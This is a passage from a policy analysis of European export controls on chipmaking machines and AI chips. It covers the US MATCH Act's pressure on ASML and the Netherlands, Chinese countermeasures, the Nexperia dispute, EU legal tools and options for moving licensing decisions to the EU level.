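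Servicing income would be harder to replace, because the machines are already in China. Services make up about 25% of ASML's revenue worldwide. If the share were the same in China, services would bring in a little over €2 billion of the roughly €9 billion in revenue expected there this year. The licensing concession therefore matters financially even if ASML sells no new machines.

ASML's German suppliers, including Zeiss (optics) and Trumpf (lasers), would also lose orders. Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan get an even larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times.

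### Gaps between allies and fair competition

The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that controls fail if a Chinese chipmaker can buy from one ally what another refuses to sell. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says the bill aims to keep adversaries from buying critical equipment they cannot build themselves. Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times. The Dutch licensed or left unrestricted many sales in that period, which supports the sponsors' view that case-by-case licensing has not stopped China from building capacity.

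American controls also leave a gap in servicing. Since October 2022, American law has barred US citizens from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence. ASML's engineers who are not US citizens could continue that work if Dutch law allowed it. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, presents the bill as a way to close this "allied gap".

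The sponsors also want fair competition for American toolmakers. This argument is stronger for etching and deposition machines than for lithography machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research compete directly with Tokyo Electron and ASM International in etching or deposition, so a rule that binds only the American companies can shift their sales to these rivals. No American company makes competing lithography machines for high-volume chip production, so ASML's sales of those machines take no business from American toolmakers.

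The case against a broad ban is that immersion machines also make ordinary chips. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which carmakers and electronics companies use in large numbers. Hindustan Times expects supplies to tighten if Chinese factories cannot expand. It also reports that local suppliers' share of Chinese spending on chipmaking tools has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. This rise under the existing controls is consistent with ASML's warning that further curbs would help Chinese competitors, but subsidies may have caused much of it.

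### Who decides about Dutch machines?

The Dutch government's main objection is about who has authority over its export controls. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), argued that every country is responsible for its own security policy and therefore for its own export controls. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). He also warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. The exemption for foreign-owned factories makes that unlikely, unless American officials read the broadest clauses literally.

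Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill unnecessary because existing rules and agreements already deal with the risk, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. Judging each sale separately lets officials distinguish a factory making car chips from one making AI processors, which a general ban cannot do. But SMIC makes both kinds of chip, and a company can move production between its factories after receiving a licence. Case-by-case licensing works only if officials can check for such moves, and the Dutch do not publish such checks.

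On 30 November, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič supported the Dutch position on behalf of the EU. He said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", that EU controls were effective and that "there is no leakage". The wording comes from *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Šefčovič's claim about leakage is plausible for lithography machines, since nobody has shown publicly that one reached a forbidden buyer, but it is too strong for EU exports in general. The European Court of Auditors found European parts in Russian weapons, and a Rotterdam court convicted an engineer of sending chip files to Russia. The claim also does not address the sponsors' main complaint, which is about machines that ASML sold to China legally, so even perfect enforcement of the Dutch rules would not satisfy them.

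Some Americans object to the bill for a different reason. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, argues that Trump already has enough power to press the Dutch and that a fixed deadline would limit what he can offer them. Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If the Act is law by then, Trump will have less freedom to make concessions.

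### Washington's own chip sales to China

European critics point out that the United States wants to stop Dutch machine sales to China while allowing some American AI chips to be sold there. "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense," the Dutch politician Bart Groothuis said. According to The Business Times, the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same peak computing power as the H100, so it too needs an EU export licence.

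Selling China chips while withholding the machines needed to make them can be consistent if the aim is to keep China relying on American chips. A chip provides a fixed amount of computing power, so a buyer that wants more depends on the next delivery, while a lithography machine can help make chips for decades.

But that reasoning is about market position as well as security. The United States will find it hard to tell the Dutch that Chinese AI threatens their safety while it takes a share of the revenue from chips that support that AI. This criticism applies more to the administration than to Congress, where Elizabeth Warren, for example, supports restrictions on both chips and chipmaking machines.

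The gap may also be narrowing. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Eastland, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure attached to the defence bill, would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. The H200 is one generation older, so that provision alone would not ban it.

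### American rules inside European data centres

The same package of bills could affect AI chips that Europeans have already imported. The AI Overwatch Act contains provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centres. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department also adopted a rule as a first step towards blocking access to clusters large enough to train advanced models.

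EU export law does not currently require a licence when a Chinese company rents ordinary computing time on Nvidia H100 chips in Sweden. The Swedish operator might still have to refuse the customer under American law, because the chips remain subject to American rules after they leave the United States.

The Chip Security Act, the third measure in the package, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia has announced that it will require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. The software could help a European authority discover that a licensed server has been moved, but it serves American audits, so European governments would presumably have to ask for the information.

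### China's control of critical minerals

China's strongest leverage over European industry comes from materials. China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium, which manufacturers use in radar, fast chargers and LEDs. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its order on chipmaking machines, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need a licence. The timing suggests that China was responding to allied chip controls, although American measures were probably a more important reason than the Dutch order.

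In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets made with them. Although the dispute was with the United States, the requirement applied to every foreign buyer. Carmakers use these magnets in electric motors and many smaller parts. Within two months, some European suppliers shut production lines because Chinese officials had not approved their orders.

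That October, China announced a rule similar to America's. A foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to ship certain products between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value. Officials would have decided case by case on materials for chips at 14 nanometres or below and for the equipment used to make them. China suspended the October rule until 10 November 2026 as part of a truce with Washington, but the April controls stayed in place.

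A rule of this kind could put ASML under two foreign licensing systems. Its machines use strong magnets to position wafers, so an EUV machine for TSMC could need Chinese approval for its materials and American approval for its technology. China would struggle to detect small quantities of these materials inside a finished machine, but it could demand information from ASML's suppliers before selling them more.

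### Penalties for obeying foreign rules

Chinese law also creates risks for companies that comply with foreign restrictions. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets a company harmed this way sue in a Chinese court. The commerce ministry can put foreign companies on an "unreliable entity list" and bar them from trade or investment. In October 2025 it listed TechInsights, a Canadian firm that had analysed Huawei's chips.

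Suppose Washington refused ASML a licence to repair a machine at SMIC. If ASML's Chinese subsidiary refused the work, SMIC could claim that the subsidiary was enforcing a discriminatory American rule. If the subsidiary did the repair, ASML could face American penalties. China has a reason not to push ASML too hard because its chipmakers need the company's help, but that reason weakens once ASML stops helping them.

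*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's criticism when the chip measures entered the defence bill in July. According to *ASML Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, Sjoerdsma has seen no sign of retaliation against the Netherlands, because Beijing regards the bill as an American matter. If the Dutch adopted the required controls themselves, they would keep formal control over the licences, but China could retaliate against them because the refusals would be Dutch decisions.

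### Nexperia and the car factories

The Nexperia dispute was an early example of this problem for Europe. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which often cost a few cents each, and a car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but sends most of the chips to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging and testing.

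On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to any subsidiary they own at least half of. Wingtech was on the list, so the rule covered its subsidiary Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods to give itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, who was Wingtech's founder.

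The Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, cited serious governance problems and denied acting on American orders. But court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Carmakers had little stock and could not switch suppliers at once, because they have to test a replacement part before using it. Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop production, and Bosch cut working hours at plants that make car electronics.

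The pressure eased after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 30 October. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, and China began to exempt chips for civilian use. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November, but the court's measures against the chief executive remained in force.

Nexperia's chips are far too simple to fall under Annex I, yet a shortage of them threatened European industry within weeks. The dispute began with an American rule and eased after an American deal with China, to which the EU was not a party. The Dutch order was not an export control, so the case does not prove that China would respond the same way if a licence for a lithography machine were refused. But a government considering such a refusal has to consider the possible harm to carmakers as well as to ASML.

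### The Blocking Statute

The Dutch want the EU to quickly examine which of its laws could protect companies from the MATCH Act. The Blocking Statute, adopted in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. It also bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws and lets companies sue for losses they cause.

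The statute would apply only after the Commission added the relevant American law to the annex by a delegated act. The Commission added renewed American sanctions on Iran to the annex in June 2018, and the change took effect two months later.

Large European companies left Iran anyway, because access to American customers and banks was worth more than their Iranian business. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may have to prove that it ended a contract for some reason other than American sanctions. But the court also required judges to consider whether the penalty for leaving would be disproportionate.

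ASML would face a harder choice than most of those companies. If it supplied SMIC against American orders, it could lose components it needs for the machines it sells everywhere else. The statute cannot compel ASML's American plant or suppliers to ship parts, because they must obey American law. If ASML complied with the American orders instead, it could face penalties at home.

The company could ask the Commission for permission to comply, arguing that refusing would seriously damage it. The Commission would probably have to agree, and the statute would then have achieved very little. The statute might be most useful as a legal record of the EU's objection, but even that would bring legal costs and uncertainty for the company the EU wants to protect.

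### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, targets the foreign government rather than the European company. It applies when a country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The MATCH Act fits this description well, since it would restrict Dutch exports unless the Netherlands adopted particular controls, and would lift the restrictions once it did. Washington could reply that it is only controlling the use of its own technology for security reasons. The EU would have to consider whether this security concern was legitimate and internationally recognised.

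Any response goes through several stages:

- The Commission investigates, normally for no more than four months.
- The Council has about eight to ten weeks to decide whether there is coercion. It needs at least 15 governments representing 65% of the EU's population.
- The Commission seeks a settlement with the other country.
- If that fails, it can impose countermeasures, which member states can still reject by a qualified majority. It has about six months to prepare them.

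The full procedure could take about a year, longer than either version of the MATCH Act gives allies. But the EU can act against a threat, so the Commission could have begun before Congress voted.

Possible countermeasures include tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts and restrictions on exports. Europe's most powerful option would be to restrict ASML from supplying or servicing machines for American chipmakers, which also depend on them. Jetten would not say whether the Netherlands would use that leverage, but said the country had to be prepared for anything.

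Cutting off ASML's American customers would damage the company too. The United States accounts for about 12.5% of its sales, according to *ASML Aktie*, so ASML could suffer a second large loss on top of the one in China. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs or by withholding components. Broader countermeasures against American services would spread the cost across Europe, and governments of countries that sell no chipmaking equipment would have to accept it for the sake of a mainly Dutch and German industry.

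France has backed the Dutch. Its trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that all EU instruments remained available but that France would not "react impulsively". According to Digi24, Šefčovič asked ministers to handle the matter discreetly to avoid provoking Washington. A threat would be credible only if enough governments to win the Council vote supported it publicly. By early December, governments had expressed solidarity but had not committed to any particular measure.

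## Should export control powers move to the EU level?

Parliament and the Council could legally move most decisions on dual-use exports from national governments to the EU level, so the obstacles are mainly political. Governments have accepted a common list of controlled items, and since 2025 they have let the Commission add items to it without international agreement, but they still decide on each licence themselves. The Commission wants faster common controls but has not publicly asked for the power to issue licences.

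### Why both sides can claim the law

The EU treaties make trade policy an exclusive EU power, so member states may legislate on it only with the EU's authorisation. They also make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. A rule that stops a company from selling military-grade equipment abroad seems to fall under both trade policy and national security.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided such a case in *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995). Werner, a German company, had installed a repair shop with a foundry in Libya between 1979 and 1982. In 1991 it applied to export a vacuum furnace there. That September, Germany added such furnaces to its control list for Libya alone, because it feared they would help the Libyan missile programme. The authorities refused the licence and Werner sued. The Frankfurt court suspected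 that the government was protecting Germany's reputation more than its security, and asked the Court of Justice whether EU trade law allowed the refusal.

The judges held that a rule restricting exports is trade policy even when its purpose is security. Otherwise a government could leave the common policy by calling a measure a security measure. A national restriction therefore needs specific authorisation from the EU. The judges found it in a 1969 regulation that let member states restrict exports on grounds of public security, which they read to include the risk of a serious disturbance to a country's foreign relations. EU law therefore did not prevent Germany from requiring a licence on that ground. In Leifer, decided the same day, the court took the same view of what counts as trade policy.

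The two claims are compatible because they concern different decisions. The EU decides what kinds of export restriction are lawful and who administers them. A national government decides whether a particular sale threatens its security, and acts on that judgment under powers granted by EU law.

EU legislators have changed this division of powers before. In 1994, governments put the control list in a foreign policy decision, separate from the trade regulation, which let member states keep their own public security controls "pending a greater degree of harmonization". The 2000 regulation brought the list into trade law but left licence applications to national authorities. National licensing is therefore a choice that Parliament and the Council could reverse, although they probably could not force a government to approve a sale that it considered a threat to its essential security.

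In a policy brief from a Brussels university, Bora and Rueda (2025) list unanimity as one obstacle to a common regime, because governments regard export controls as foreign and security policy. Many governments do see them that way, but the Dual-Use Regulation is trade legislation, so the Council can amend it by qualified majority if Parliament agrees.

### How far can a government stretch "public security"?

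The court has since limited what restrictions a government can justify as a matter of security. During the shortages of the Covid-19 pandemic, Hungary required companies to notify exports of construction materials and gave itself the right to buy the goods first. It argued that it needed the materials for critical infrastructure. *Free Movement of Goods* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment of 13 November 2025, reports that Hungary had not shown that the shortage was a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Without that justification, its restrictions on exports to non-EU countries infringed the EU's exclusive power over trade.

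According to *Objectives, effects and legal admissibility of creating restrictions on export of goods* (Szydło, 2025), the judgment gives public security the same strict meaning for exports to non-EU countries as for trade between member states. A government cannot invoke public security for purely economic aims, and any export restriction it imposes must be proportionate.

The Hungarian case concerned the general regulation on exports, but Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation, the basis for national control lists, also refers to public security. A court would probably read the phrase in a similar way. A list meant to keep chipmaking machines out of weapons programmes should pass this test, but one meant to preserve a country's technological lead, or its access to foreign technology, would be easier to challenge. The Commission could bring such a challenge, as it did against Hungary. It has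 had little reason to do so over chips, since many of the items on national lists later went into Annex I.

Szydło also warned that conflicting national interests might prevent agreement on common restrictions for goods such as chipmaking equipment. The first EU-wide control list entries for many of those machines took effect two days after the Hungarian judgment. Governments have found it easier to agree on which goods to list than on who should decide whether a sale can go ahead.

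### What the Commission wanted in 2024

In its White Paper, the European Commission based its case on the single market, speed and bargaining power. On the single market, it argued that a national control fails if the same product can leave the EU from another member state. An entry in Annex I solves that problem because all 27 countries must apply it from the same day, though they may still make different licensing decisions.

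The Commission cited the sanctions against Russia as proof that the EU can impose export restrictions quickly and uniformly. The example is weaker than it looks, because the Council needs unanimity to adopt sanctions. Governments moved fast in 2022 without giving up their vetoes because nearly all of them saw the same threat, but they agree much less about China. The Commission did acknowledge that sanctions and dual-use controls have different legal bases and decision-making rules.

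The Commission's argument about bargaining power best fits the Dutch experience. Member states negotiate individually in the international regimes, without first preparing a common EU position. A country with valuable technology can therefore face demands from allies and threats of retaliation from the countries it restricts, without the bargaining power of the single market. CSIS's *Unveiling the European Union's Major Economic Security Update* notes that recent American chip controls "ran through The Hague rather than Brussels", which confused the Commission's efforts to develop a more uniform approach.

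A common position would not necessarily have served the Dutch better. Most of the 27 member states have no comparable industry, and some might have traded ASML's sales for American concessions on cars or steel. The EU can also speak for a member state without controlling its export licences, as its trade commissioner did by publicly backing the Dutch in the dispute over the MATCH Act.

The better argument for giving other countries a say is that they share the consequences. China's retaliation over Nexperia also disrupted German industry, and China could respond similarly if the Dutch government refused a licence for a chipmaking machine. The Dutch government can currently refuse one without anyone's consent.

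### The Council's reply

In May 2024 the Council of the European Union answered that national controls "remain a Member State competence" and are a means of addressing national security concerns. This is correct as an account of Article 9 but goes too far as a claim about the treaties, because under the Werner judgment governments have this power only as long as EU law grants it. Ministers also said they did not necessarily agree with the Commission's analysis, and asked the Commission to "first and foremost" implement the existing Regulation.

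The Commission proposed a forum where senior officials from the member states and the Commission would prepare common positions and coordinate action abroad. The Council replied that it already had one, its Working Party on Dual-Use Goods. It encouraged the country holding the Council presidency to call high-level meetings of that group when necessary, in a secure and confidential format. The Commission therefore got more senior discussions but no new body, and the discussions take place within the Council, which is made up of national governments. Because the meetings are confidential, outsiders cannot judge whether they have produced common positions.

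The Commission also planned to bring forward its evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation, which the Regulation requires between September 2026 and September 2028, to the first quarter of 2025, after a supporting study in 2024. The Council only took note of this plan. It preferred to wait because some provisions were still untested or not yet in use, and it asked for member states to have a say in the study's terms of reference. The public consultation opened in July 2026, more than a year later than the Commission had intended and about seven weeks before the period set by the Regulation began.

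### Where governments, Parliament and industry stand

The Netherlands has defended national control most openly, though mainly against Washington. Its argument that each country is responsible for its own export controls would apply equally to licensing by Brussels. But in November 2025 the Dutch moved their most advanced immersion machines from the national list to the EU list, while still deciding the licences themselves. They are evidently less worried about a common list than about a common licensing authority.

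France has supported a common policy on technology exports in general terms. In March 2023 Laurence Boone, then its minister for European affairs, said that the EU needed to complete its doctrine on which technologies it was willing to export and to which countries. The Commission's White Paper cited this remark as a sign that governments wanted better control. But a shared doctrine would not require France to give up its licensing decisions, and both France and Germany accepted the Council's reply in 2024.

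Eight member states (Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia) are outside the Missile Technology Control Regime and must apply controls that they had no vote on. The Commission presented this as a reason for a common EU voice, but it did not quote any of the eight governments. Their interest in being heard does not prove that they want to hand over licensing. The Article 17 route has already helped Cyprus, which has no vote in Wassenaar, because the Commission sought commitments on chips from every member state.

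The most ambitious idea in Parliament came from a committee. According to Bora and Rueda, its 2023 draft recommendations proposed a "dedicated European Export Control Agency" to oversee the dual-use system. The draft does not commit the whole Parliament, but Parliament has since let both of the Commission's chip updates pass, which suggests that most members are comfortable with EU-wide listing, or at least not opposed enough to stop it.

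Companies mostly want uniform and more predictable rules. Bora and Rueda describe ASML as willing to implement reforms but do not say which ones. Bitkom, a German association of more than 2,200 digital companies, called for abolishing national control lists in *On the reform of European export controls*, published in February 2024. It wanted an EU spokesperson with a negotiating mandate to represent member states in talks on export controls. But it wanted the EU to add items to Annex I only after reaching consensus with partner countries, including India. The EU did not meet that condition in 2025 or 2026.

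In its *Contribution to public consultation on white paper on export controls* (2024), the European technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE supported a political forum as long as industry could take part. It asked officials to consider whether buyers could get the same item elsewhere, whether a control was enforceable and whether it would provoke retaliation. It also wanted clearer licensing criteria and one EU-wide list of prohibited customers, so that companies could automate their checks.

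Neither association asked for the Commission to issue licences. Bitkom stressed the value of close contact between companies and their national authorities, which would be hard for a central office to replace.

### Did France and Germany reject any role for the Commission?

In a discussion of dual-use reform, Bora and Rueda quote the French and German defence ministers as saying that "the Commission has no role to play" in export controls, and present the remark as a reaction to the Commission's efforts to set the agenda. The ministers were almost certainly talking about weapons, not dual-use goods. They were rejecting the Commission's attempts to ease trade in arms within the EU.

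The context supports the same reading. In France, the economy ministry runs dual-use licensing, not defence ministers. Just before the quotation, Bora and Rueda give the example of a planned fighter aircraft, for which France, Germany and Spain have their own agreement on exports.

The remark also matches an older French position on arms. In December 2021 Alice Guitton, a senior French defence official, said that the EU's founding treaties guarantee a "national prerogative" over weapons sales, according to Defense News' *German proposal for an EU arms export regime faces uphill battle* (2021). At the time, Germany's new coalition wanted more binding European rules on arms exports. That aim is compatible with the later remark, because governments can agree on binding rules without involving the Commission.

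Arms exports have a different legal basis. Member states coordinate them under the EU's foreign and security policy, through a 2008 common position that leaves each decision to the exporting country. The law article *A constitutional perspective on EU arms controls* argues that part of arms export control belongs under trade policy. In January 2026, members of the European Parliament proposed giving the Commission oversight of arms export licences, according to SGGP's *EU muốn siết kiểm soát xuất khẩu vũ khí*, a Vietnamese report based on the French newspaper *La Tribune*. French critics saw the proposal as a partial surrender of sovereignty.

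The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what the French and German governments think about chips, though it does suggest how they might react if the Commission asked for the power to license dual-use goods sold to foreign armies.

### Four ways to share the decisions

The proposals range from the present voluntary system to a new EU institution.

| Option | Law needed | What it would fix | Who objects |
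|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary coordination of national lists | None, since the recommendation of April 2025 provides for it | Governments would hear of new lists before adoption | No known opponent, though Bitkom wants to go further and abolish national lists |
| A faster EU listing power | An amendment to Article 17 | Gaps between national lists, and legal doubts about items that no regime has agreed | The Council, which wants full use of existing powers first; Bitkom, if partners do not adopt the same controls |
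| Joint licensing rules | An amendment to the Regulation's licensing provisions | Different decisions and waiting times for similar sales | Member states that resisted deadlines in the last reform |
| An EU export control agency | A new or amended regulation, with a budget and staff | Shortages of specialists and uneven enforcement | Probably most governments, if the agency decided licences |

Voluntary coordination suits governments because they keep all their current powers. It is also the only option that needs no negotiation with Parliament. But it does not require governments to remove the differences between their control lists.

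A faster listing power would go further. In the White Paper, the Commission asked whether EU law should allow new common controls without a full legislative procedure. Article 5 of the Regulation already permits such controls, but only on surveillance technology that no regime has listed. It requires coordinated action by all member states, and nobody had used it by January 2024. The current Article 17 route may have the same weakness, since one government could refuse to commit.

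Legislators could remove that veto by letting a qualified majority of governments approve new entries to the list. The Netherlands has about 4% of the EU's population, so the others could outvote it on a machine that only ASML makes. To block the entry, the Dutch would need at least three allies, and together they would need more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and one other country would be enough. If the Dutch lost the vote, ASML would have to apply for licences, but the Dutch authority could still grant them. This makes majority voting on the list easier to accept than majority voting on sales.

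Joint licensing rules would cover what happens after an item is listed. The Commission tried something similar in the last reform. According to Bora and Rueda, it wanted to change the time limits for processing applications, but member states reduced the idea to a mention in the non-binding preamble. Alternatively, the EU could make one country's refusal binding on the others, which now only have to consult that country. A buyer refused an AI server in one country could then not get it by applying in another. The disadvantage is that the most cautious of the 27 authorities would decide for all of them.

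An agency would be the largest change, though its effect would depend on its powers. Bora and Rueda suggest the EU could build a supranational system by expanding the existing coordination groups. An agency that only gave advice could employ the chip specialists that small countries cannot justify hiring, help customs officers classify goods, and check whether exported servers were still in place. Governments would have less reason to resist an advisory agency, because their own officials would still sign the licences.

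An agency that decided licences would face harder problems. The Court of Justice limits how much political discretion the EU may hand to an agency, and weighing a sale to China against the risk of retaliation is highly political, so the Commission might have to take the final decision. Officials also often rely on secret intelligence about a buyer, and the treaties allow a government to withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. A central office could therefore have less information than the national authority it replaced.

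For chips, the most useful step short of creating an agency would be to make it harder for one member state to undercut another's refusal of an export licence. Annex I already covers the main AI chips across the EU, so a power to list items faster would add less now than in 2024. The remaining differences between member states are mainly in how their 27 authorities judge the same buyer.

### The Joint Communication of December 2025

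The European Commission did not ask for new export control powers when it updated its economic security policy on 3 December 2025. In *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), issued jointly with the EU's foreign policy chief, it promised an overall evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation, including how the growing use of unilateral controls affects the single market. It also said it would "continue exploring with Member States" how to adopt European controls on emerging technologies efficiently.

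This was more cautious than the White Paper, in which the Commission had asked whether it needed another legal provision. The Commission may have felt less urgency because the first chip entries had taken effect under Article 17 less than three weeks earlier. It still warned that implementation and enforcement of dual-use controls were becoming more fragmented, and it counted unjustified foreign export controls on European products among the risks to strategic industries. It also promised to review the Blocking Statute to make it easier for companies to use against foreign sanctions.

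The Commission also returned to the idea of senior coordination, recommending that each member state appoint a national economic security adviser. It said it would bring these advisers together regularly to work on investment, supply chains and research as well as exports. Unlike the Council's working party, they would meet at the Commission's invitation, but they would have no power over licences. CSIS describes the strategy as a coordination effort and not a legal text, because national security is the responsibility of the member states.

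### The evaluation that opened in July 2026

The European Commission's evaluation is the next formal opportunity to reconsider who decides on export controls. According to the Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026), the evaluation should identify shortcomings in the current system and draw lessons for making it more effective. The Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* was open to anyone from 23 July to 15 October 2026.

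The Commission is evaluating the Regulation against its original aims, which include preventing dangerous exports, protecting human rights, reducing paperwork and making governments report more. It must also examine the separate rules on surveillance technology. *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, adds that the evaluation will consider fair competition between exporters, the global competitiveness of European industry, and effects on innovation and international research. Businesses and researchers had until 11 September to complete their own surveys. In *EU Commission*, PwC expects detailed interviews with some affected companies to follow.

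MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission thinks the rules may need to change to address new security threats while reducing the burden on businesses. Those goals can conflict, since each item added to the control list creates more licence applications. Wider general licences for trusted destinations would ease the conflict, but they would do little for a company whose customers are in Taiwan or China.

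The Commission does not appear to have published a summary of the responses as of early December 2026. The detailed positions of Bitkom and DIGITALEUROPE date from 2024, before the EU list included AI chips, so they cannot show how exporters have coped with the new entries or whether the associations still hold them.

The Commission has until September 2028 to report its findings to Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee. It would then have to propose any new law separately. The last negotiations took over four years. If the Commission reported at the deadline, proposed a reform immediately and faced equally long negotiations, the new rules would not be ready until after September 2032. The Commission's present listing power comes up for renewal before then, in September 2031.
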